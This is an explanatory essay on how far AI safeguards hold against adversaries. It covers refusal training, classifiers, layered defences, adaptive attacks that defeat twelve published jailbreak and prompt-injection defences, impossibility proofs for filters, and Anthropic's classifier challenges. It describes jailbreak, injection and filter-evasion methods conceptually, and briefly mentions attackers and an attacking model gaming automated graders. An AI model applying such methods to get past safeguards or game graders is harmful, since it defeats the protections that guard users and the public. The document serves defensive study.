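# Can AI safety mechanisms be relied on against an adversary?

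## Safety mechanisms and the adversaries they face

A safeguard is any mechanism meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, the trained network that produces the answers. Others are separate programs, account rules and human reviewers that a developer places around it. Developers now rely heavily on these safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution in 2025, either because new models had triggered early-warning tests or because the developers could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon.

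Whether safeguards can be relied on against someone who wants them to fail depends on three questions. Will a model keep refusing harmful requests, and its filters keep blocking them, while a capable person works to defeat them? Can anyone trust an AI defender, meaning an AI system that detects, blocks or responds to attacks or makes repairs, when the attacker is also an AI system? And will an automated defence stay within the limits its owners intend, or will it hit the wrong target or escalate, with each response stronger or wider in reach than the last? A good answer to one question does not settle the others, since a defence that no attacker can get past may still do a great deal of damage to bystanders.

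### What each safeguard can see and stop

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, this training changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, but much of biology and computer security is useful to both defenders and attackers.

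A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that screens a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and can block them. Some classifiers read an answer while the model is still producing it and stop it partway. Another kind, the linear probe, needs less computing power. It reads the numbers the model computes while working and may detect a problem even when the text looks innocent, though developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model. The weakness of classifiers is that they can judge only what they read, so one that reads a single exchange at a time can miss a harmful project in which no exchange is worth blocking by itself.

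Monitoring can catch some of what real-time filters miss, but more slowly. Developers can look for patterns in logs and account histories, and human reviewers can settle ambiguous cases. But human review is hard to scale, and people who supervise an automated system tend to trust it too much (automation bias).

Access rules work without judging content. Identity checks, tiers of access and bans determine who may use a model. Permissions and sandboxes (closed environments with few connections to the outside) determine what the model can access. The Forum argues that they still limit the damage when every other safeguard has failed. They also limit the work a model can do, since a sandbox is not much use when an agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps) has to change something on a live system.

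The Forum lists several possible responses to an alarm, including blocking the answer, ending the session, passing the case to a human and, in severe cases, going to the police. It says that developers typically match the response to the severity of the threat. When a chatbot blocks an answer by mistake, it annoys one user, but a mistake can do far more harm when the available responses include disabling a computer or firing a missile.

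### Who attacks, and with what access

The textbook chapter *Schneider on Security* advises builders to decide which threats to address before designing any defences, since they may otherwise defend against the wrong adversary. AI systems face a wide range of adversaries.

Adversaries range from an ordinary user who tries a jailbreak (a way of using a model that makes its safeguards fail) copied from social media to teams of experts. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) plan for someone more determined than the ordinary user, a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Xander Davies reported in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his expert team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had broken every model it had tried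 to test. The team was red-teaming (attacking a system with authorisation to find its weaknesses) and looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain.

States have more money and patience than other adversaries, and their attacks produce less data. Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that vandalism by large crowds produces enough records to forecast statistically, but that one-off attacks by hostile governments are nearly impossible to forecast this way.

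The adversary may also be an AI system that a person has directed at a target or that is pursuing a goal its owners never intended. It can be a problem without being cleverer than a human expert, because it can make far more attempts, in parallel and at any hour, and the number of attempts matters a lot.

An attacker's access to a model can matter more than their skill. Someone who can only send prompts faces every safeguard the developer runs. A customer with permission to train the model further can weaken its refusals, although the filters around it may remain. Anyone who has the weights, the model's trained parameters, can run it on their own machines without the developer's classifiers, logs or bans. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and alter it. Davies saw much less progress in protecting models whose weights the attacker can manipulate.

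Attackers can carry out a prompt injection without an account on the AI system they target. They place text in material the system will read, such as a web page or a log, and the system wrongly follows it as an instruction. The *International AI Safety Report* compiles developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, counting an attack as successful if it worked within ten attempts. The success rate fell over the period but was still relatively high at the end.

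### Why an average failure rate does not measure security

If a filter mishandles one in a thousand messages from ordinary users, who trigger its errors only by chance, its owner can plan for roughly that failure rate. An attacker searches for a message the filter mishandles and then sends it again, so the filter can fail more often under attack than in ordinary use.

Computer security researchers had to design against adversaries long before language models. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham described cryptographic protocols of perhaps two to five messages in which researchers were still finding bugs years after publication. They attributed this to the hostile opponent, who makes the designer's task like programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

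In Littlewood and Strigini's notation, $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a defence misses a particular attack $x$, and $P(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is the attack that arrives. The average miss rate is then $Q = \sum_x P(x)\,\theta(x)$. The defence determines $\theta$, but the attacker chooses $P$. Suppose a filter misses 90% of one rare kind of attack, which makes up 1% of the test set, and 1% of all other attacks. Its average miss rate on the test set is under 2%, but an attacker who has found the rare kind gets through 90% of the time.

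An attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests on which an attack gets past the safeguards, depends on the attack as well as the defence. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Given one of each, it would rank the harmful one as more suspicious about 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts that they had optimised against it. Another of their safeguards, a classifier, let through 3% of harmful requests under one attack and 19% under a different attack that used a thirtieth of the search effort. Their main target was a small, weakly protected model from 2023, so the percentages are poor evidence about current products, though success rates for those products also depend on the attack used.

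A safety mechanism's worst case is hard to measure directly, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Earlier research on fooling image classifiers limited the attacker, for example to changing each pixel by at most 8 parts in 255, so a computer could search automatically for the most damaging change. Even that restricted problem remains largely unsolved. With a language model, any text might be an attack, and people are still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. When testers find nothing, this shows only that those testers found no attack in the time they had. It is stronger evidence if they were adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their attack in response.

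Probability is still useful against an adversary, as Littlewood and Strigini firmly argue. The attacker may know exactly what he is doing, but the system's owner doesn't know when he will attack or what he will try, and that is ordinary uncertainty. They suggest measuring something like the time until the first successful intrusion. The number of hours a red team needs to break a model is a crude version of this measure.

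### What a second layer is worth

Because every safeguard misses some attacks, the standard advice is defence in depth, which means arranging several safeguards so that an attack must get past all of them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines the strategy as "multiple layers of independent safeguards", and its strength depends heavily on that independence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the calculation. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack gets past all of them is the product $\prod_i m_i$. The product needs correcting when their failures are related.

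If three safety layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. An adversary who makes 1,000 independent tries still has about a 63% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$).

Suppose instead that an attack that gets past the first layer has a 50% chance of getting past each later one. Then 2.5% of attacks get through all three layers (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the attacker needs about 40 tries for the same odds of success that took 1,000 before.

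This can happen even when no layer is badly built, as long as some attacks are hard for every layer to stop. If three layers always stop the same 80% of attacks, and each independently stops the remaining 20% half the time, then each layer tested alone still stops 90%. But the share of attacks that passes all three is 0.2 × 0.5³, which is the same 2.5%. An attacker who works out which attacks are in the harder 20% and uses only those succeeds 12.5% of the time, and has roughly a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries.

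The correction has a standard form, which Littlewood and Strigini take from research on redundant software. For two defences A and B,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where the covariance is large when the attacks that A tends to miss are the ones that B tends to miss. For two layers of the example just given, the product is 1% and the covariance is 4%, so the correction is four times the size of the estimate it corrects.

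*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a set of gates on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. An action that got past one judge therefore got past the other about half the time. Pairing a judge with 174 fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules missed 13.4% and the judge 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected from independent misses.

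Yang converts such results into an effective number of layers, $n = \ln P_{\text{joint}} / \ln g$, where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the rate at which all the layers miss together and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two independent layers would score 2. Any two judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, and the rules plus one judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. A second judge therefore still helps, but adds less than a full independent layer would. However, no attacker was adapting to these gates, and Yang warns against treating a score near 2 as protection from an attacker who targets what both layers miss.

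Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around one model against an attacker who could adapt. Wherever their data could resolve a difference, attacks got through the combined safeguards more often than predicted by multiplying the rates measured for each safeguard separately.

Adding different kinds of safety layer works better than adding more of the same kind. An older example from Littlewood and Strigini illustrates this with the internet's thirteen root name servers, the machines at the top of its address system. Attacking all thirteen takes thirteen times the work of attacking one if the attacker must guess a separate, well-chosen password for each, but hardly any extra work if they all share one flaw. Littlewood and Strigini advise making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. They also advise measuring performance by type of attack,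 because an overall average hides which attacks get past which layers.

Adding layers also increases false alarms, because an attack must get past every layer but any single layer can block a harmless request. Three layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests will together block about 3% if their errors are independent. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, the predicted refusal rate for harmless test prompts, based on measuring the layers separately, was 60%, but the actual rate was 83%. That is an extreme case, but adding detectors to any automatic defence tends to increase false alarms, and the harm they do depends on how the defence responds when triggered.

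### Three things that "rely on" can mean

People who say they rely on a safeguard may mean one of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that it never fails, that defeating it takes more resources than the attacker will commit, or that someone still has time to respond when it fails.

Nobody can currently support the claim that a safety mechanism never fails for a large language model open to the public. One reason is Davies's record of breaking every model. Another is that mathematical proofs of safety, the only kind of evidence that could in principle establish this claim, do not yet scale to large models. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, such proofs also assume that conditions in use match those in testing.

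Safeguards can make a model take longer to break, and by this measure they have improved. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about ten minutes to break the earlier one and more than seven hours to break the later one. He credits targeted investment by the developers, such as separate classifiers, and sees little sign that greater capability alone makes models robust. Protection still varies by type of request and by company. On one model, the team needed around five hours for biological misuse and around ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about thirty minutes to about five hours. Davies calls time a rough metric.

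Clymer and colleagues show how to get from such hours to an estimate of risk. In their model the expected yearly damage is

$$R = aD\int p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from a success, $f(t)$ the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after investing time $t$. Safeguards work by delay. Someone who would have needed 60 days with an unprotected model, and who loses another 30 to jailbreaking, has after 90 days the chance that they would otherwise have had after 60. If few attackers would stay that long, the risk drops. The authors call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the willingness to pay comes from expert judgement.

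Once one attacker has done the work of breaking a safeguard, others may not have to repeat it. The ten-minute break in Davies's comparison used a public attack that his team already knew. A novice may be unable to do seven hours of expert work, but could use the result if an expert posted it. Stopping a novice with $30,000 is also very little evidence that a safeguard would stop a state.

Clymer and colleagues therefore add the claim about time. Their hypothetical developer keeps a red team working after release, watches for jailbreaks in circulation, and promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of a warning. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards completely ineffective. Risk takes three months to cross the limit because a novice's project is slow, so responding within a month is quick enough. Both the one-month deadline and the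 simulation's settings are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues say the argument fails if a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

Relying on a safeguard in this last way requires someone to notice the failure, have the means to act, and act before the harm is done. The developer of an open-weight model lacks the means, because it cannot take back copies that other people hold. During an attack on a computer network, or when a missile is in the air, a person may have only minutes or seconds to respond, which is too little time to weigh much. Owners then have a strong reason to let the machine respond on its own, but an adversary can provoke that response, and it can also go wrong when no adversary is involved.

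## Twelve published defences tested by attackers who adapted

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, adapting the attack to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

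The twelve defences work in four ways. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to what the model reads, for example to mark which parts it should trust or to repeat the user's request. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers. Data Sentinel and MELON run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, since only the material it was reading could have prompted them.

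For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the type of attack that seemed most promising from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning (in which an attacking model improves through trial and reward), automated search and human red-teaming. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose to 96%, from the 2% its developers had reported. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost nothing, but the attackers got past it in every case. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers knew nothing about the defence and 95% when they knew exactly how it worked.

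Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while an attacker tries to plant instructions in the material it reads. One of them, MetaSecAlign, is a retrained version of Llama and cannot be added to another model. For the other seven, the table gives attack success rates on two models, first for a fixed attack included in the benchmark and then for the adaptive search.

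| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

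The third column of figures is the most instructive, because GPT-5 Mini got a perfect score against the fixed attack with any of these defences and with none. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates security

A fixed list contains attacks that worked on earlier models. Developers often train or tune a defence on similar examples, so a good score may only show that the defence works against attacks they had already seen. Some developers also run an automated attack, but usually with a small budget and without adapting it to the defence.

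Researchers made this mistake before with image classifiers. They would publish a defence against images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and someone else would break it with a variant of a known attack. Training a classifier on altered images prepared in advance helped only briefly. Generating new attacks at every step of training did help, but only against the kind of alteration used in training.

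Automated attacks are less reliable against language models than against image classifiers, which is partly why developers test their defences against lists of known attacks instead. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants beat every challenge. Together, they succeeded on all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because hundreds of people may have tried a scenario that the search tried once. The best contestant to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%.

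Most individual submissions failed, though, and some defences made failure more common. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so an attacker would have needed nearly thirty times as many tries. This helps if someone is watching for repeated attempts. Other defences did not have this effect, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). These rates are rough because contestants varied a lot in skill and effort.

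### Why refusal training gives way

The main explanations for the weakness of refusal training date from 2023 and 2024 and are based on models that developers have since replaced. Later researchers have confirmed parts of these explanations and revised others.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request so that refusing conflicts with the rest of the training. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand requests in forms it was never taught to refuse.

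They built attacks from both ideas and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using only an ordinary chat interface. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 that came from the developers' own red-teaming. To check the cause, they reversed the instructions that set up one of the conflicts, and GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answers.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. A conflict between goals remains at any model size, and a more capable model may understand even more things that its safety training never covered. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects.

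*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports more recent evidence for the second cause, from combinations of techniques that a model can resist one at a time. But the survey *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood.

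*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offered a more mechanical explanation, finding that refusal depended mainly on the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. Given 330 harmful requests, a small chat version of Llama 2 opened its reply with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. Starting the reply with a stock refusal also made models with no safety training give fewer harmful answers, with the rate falling from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model can therefore look safe even if safety training has changed little more than how it starts its replies.

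To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared trained and untrained models token by token. At position $k$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, they measured

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

which is larger the more the two models disagree about what should come next. The disagreement was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful reply was under way, safety training had little left to stop it with.

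This happens because people who write refusals for training never write one that starts by helping and then stops. A model that always opens with a refusal also never gets far enough into a harmful answer for a rater to penalise it. The same shallowness helps explain why a little further training can undo refusals. In Llama 2, six small updates using 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

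Qi and colleagues added training examples in which the response starts badly and then recovers, and this often made models harder to break. Later work has extended refusal further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training models in stages produced about three times as much total suppression of unsafe text as standard training, and 2.7 times as much between tokens 20 and 100.

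*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal that a reply is harmful gets stronger as the reply goes on, although the signal is clearly readable only at certain marker tokens. On this account, the model still has the information it needs to stop, but ordinary refusal training does not use it.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

Better training might fix any of these weaknesses, so they don't show that refusal has to fail. Two groups have tried to prove something stronger.

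Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $\mathbb{P}_-$ and a well-behaved one $\mathbb{P}_+$:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+ .$$

Safety training makes $\alpha$, the weight of the bad component, very small. But a prompt changes the weights, and each sentence can shift them further. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will bring the model's average behaviour to within $\epsilon$ of a chosen level of bad behaviour, and that the number of sentences required is about

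$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right),$$

where $\beta$ measures how easy it is to tell the two components apart from a sentence of text.

The number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad behaviour becomes rarer, which favours the attacker. Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 for the behaviours they studied in Llama models, and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 4.3 sentences when $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 18 and 6.7 when it is 30. Training that made the behaviour 160,000 times rarer would mean the attacker needed between two and three more sentences.

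Common precautions make attacks harder but do not prevent them. If the developer puts standing instructions in front of every conversation, the attacker has to lengthen the prompt in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the developer samples $n$ answers and picks the best-behaved, the attacker needs only $\ln n/\beta$ more sentences.

The proof assumes that the model splits into two distinguishable components, that the bad one stays bad whatever the prompt, that the weights stay fixed, and that the system accepts a long enough prompt. If training removed a behaviour altogether, so that $\alpha$ was zero, the theorem would not apply. It also covers only the model's own output, not a separate filter or a ban on the user's account. Wolf and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a Llama 2 chat model, but they used specially trained models as stand-ins for the components, and the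 behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Those sentence counts therefore do not show how long a prompt would have to be to get weapons instructions from a current model.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to seal a message quickly so that it takes a set amount of computing time to open. If such puzzles exist, then for some models someone can easily produce harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones, because only the model has time to open the puzzle.

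A companion result covers output filters. For any model, there is another that runs about as fast and whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell those outputs from the original model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them also have limits. Further proofs show that much more powerful prompt filters can fail too, but these proofs assume that the model cooperates with the attacker.

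These theorems prove that such models exist, using examples that Ball and colleagues had to construct. They accept that these examples are contrived, but argue that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks. That is a fair warning, but it does not show that any model now on sale is impossible to filter.

The assumption about speed is more worrying than the construction. Developers want a filter to use much less computation than the model it protects, as many of the classifiers around commercial models do, and the main proof depends on that gap. The proof expresses Wei and colleagues' argument for parity mathematically. A filter as powerful as the model would remove that gap, but Ball and colleagues point out that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself is safe. They conclude that safety has to involve the model's internals, which still allows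 safeguards that read its internal activity.

### How far the twelve results carry over

Most of the twelve defences were research prototypes, and several ran on models much smaller than the leading ones. A company with a large security budget might do better. But the tests also included Model Armor, a commercial Google product, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model in 2025. GPT-5 Mini resisted better than the other models, with adaptive attacks succeeding between 47% and 81% of the time across the seven defences in the table. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger attack budget would raise those rates, though they did not test this.

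A better objection is that the attackers had a large budget. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed plenty of computing power, because a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day. In practice, the search seldom needed much. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but its successful attacks on a defended Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 14 to 46, depending on the defence.

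When the search attacked a classifier, it received the classifier's confidence score after every attempt. A company can hide that score and ban an account that is flagged dozens of times. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against any claim that these defences never fail, but weaker evidence of how long an attacker would last against a company that was monitoring for attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also left out one family of defences, in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Injections would have been certain to fail against these defences in most of the test scenarios, because planted text arrives too late to change the plan. Such defences suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful, but they don't have to recognise an attack to stop it. The filters in the table failed because they didn't recognise attacks.

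### Training against an attacker that learns

Work on image classifiers had shown the value of including an attacker in training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) applied this to language models by training an attacker and a defender together. The attacker learns to rewrite requests so that the defender misjudges whether they are harmful, the defender learns to answer safely and helpfully, and each keeps adjusting to the other. The defenders were two small models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

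Retraining greatly reduced the success rates of two automated attacks that write readable prompts. They fell from 45% and 49% to 7% and 10% on Qwen, and from 43% and 49% to 9% and 13% on Llama. The researchers had not trained against attacks that use unreadable strings, and one of these still worked about a quarter of the time on both models, down from 62% on Qwen and 43% on Llama. The success rate of a collection of jailbreaks that users had circulated online fell only from 49% to 42% on Llama.

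General knowledge scores hardly changed, but Llama refused many more harmless requests that resemble attacks. On one set of these requests, its compliance rate fell from 99% to 70%, while Qwen's fell from 100% to 94%.

Letting the attacker learn made a difference on one set of adversarial prompts. When Paulus and colleagues kept Qwen's attacker fixed, the success rate was 16.6%, compared with 8.5% when the attacker learned too. On another set, the rates were nearly the same (5.1% and 4.7%).

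These are the most encouraging numbers here, but the defence has not been tested in the way that broke the other twelve. Paulus and colleagues ran the automated attacks at their default settings. Those attacks react to the model's answers, but nobody had redesigned them to exploit this defence's weaknesses.

### How the judge changes the score

All of these jailbreak figures depend on a person or, more often, a model to judge whether an attack worked. Judging also affects training. When Paulus and colleagues trained a Qwen model using a judge that scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, attacks on the finished model succeeded 30.8% of the time on one test, rather than 8.5%. They suspect that single scores are easier for a model to exploit. Nasr and colleagues found that their own attacking model got high scores without succeeding, and they checked every successful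 attack by hand.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One of the two datasets held 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply that the widely used JailbreakBench judge marked about 85 as successful and people agreed with only 55 of those. The best judge, JADES, which breaks a harmful request into parts and scores each one, marked about 77, and people agreed with 67.

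The totals look close because the mistakes partly cancel out, but they won't always. If a share $s$ of attacks really succeeds, and a judge catches a share $r$ of the successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures, the measured rate is

$$rs + f(1-s).$$

For JailbreakBench on this dataset, $r$ is about 0.75 and $f$ about 0.12. If those rates held elsewhere, the judge would give an attack success rate of 12% for a defence that stopped every attack, and 69% for one that let 90% of attacks through.

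Mu is an independent researcher who worked alone with two small English datasets, each from the developers of one of the six judges, so the exact ranking may not last. The problem is also much smaller for prompt injection. In AgentDojo, a program checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, such as sending an email, so the success rates in the table above depend much less on opinions about what counts as harm.

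## Classifiers that screen what goes into and out of a model

The classifiers that Nasr and colleagues defeated had to detect prompt injections of every kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built classifiers for a narrower task. They screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic judges them mainly by whether they stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question. Its researchers reason that a novice making such a weapon would need detailed answers at many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on only one question would therefore be of little use to a novice, while a universal jailbreak would be as useful as a model with no safeguards.

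### From written rules to a trained filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and what it should block. Their chemical-weapons version allows high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. Classifiers trained without a list of permitted topics block too many harmless requests.

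A language model with no refusal training then writes questions that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers make more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, they add harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on all of this. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate a new set of examples.

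The first system used two classifiers. One screened the user's whole prompt before the model answered. It also checked for attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a filter that screened only the answer could not interpret a coded one.

The other classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. For a training text of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 if harmful, 0 if not), the main part of the training penalty is

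$$\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big),$$

where BCE, binary cross-entropy, grows as the estimate moves away from the true label. The sum covers every point in the text, so a classifier that recognises a harmful answer only at the end gets a high total penalty.

### Choosing the threshold

Each classifier produces a score, and its developer chooses the threshold at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks, but also more harmless requests. Because almost all requests are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms blocks many of them. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 90 of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. It then blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, and fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

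Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrongful refusals by at most half a percentage point in longer conversations, and the system could wrongly refuse at most 5% of single questions.

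Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, put a price on each kind of error instead. They work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and were building detectors for requests that seek help with computer attacks. They chose the threshold $\tau$ that minimised

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on one set of prompts and $w_i$ is its price. The price was 50 for wrongly flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for wrongly flagging a legitimate security question that resembles an attack. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. The low price on legitimate security questions shows in the results. The detector they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts but 6.7% of short security questions, so security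 professionals bear most of the inconvenience.

A difference in classifiers' thresholds can also look like a difference in their ability. When Kramár and colleagues gave two Gemini models the same instructions for spotting attacks, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of short attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9%. But Pro wrongly flagged 7% of legitimate security questions and Flash 14%, so the two may differ mainly in how readily they flag text.

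### The first tests and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues set up their first prototype to be hard to break, and as a result it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. They invited 405 people to attack it, described its architecture to them, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively participated over two months and together spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). To win the full prize, a participant had to use a single method to get answers to ten questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

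None of the 113 reports managed this. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five in full detail. The researchers found that many of the best scores came from exploiting the automated grader, for example with very long answers, rather than from getting openly harmful requests past the classifiers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a problem. The error did not count against the classifiers, but it would have helped an attacker in a real product.

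No company could sell a product that refused nearly half its users' requests, so the researchers trained smaller classifiers with more permitted topics and new thresholds, this time for chemical weapons only. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports a test with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added.

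The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance, although the effect was more noticeable on chemistry questions. These results were impressive in early 2025, but the attacks came from a prepared collection, and Nasr and colleagues later showed how poorly such collections predict what an adaptive attacker can do.

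Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers from 3 to 10 February 2025, and participants could adapt their attacks during that time. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Of these participants, 339 passed the first level, but nobody passed all eight in the first five days.

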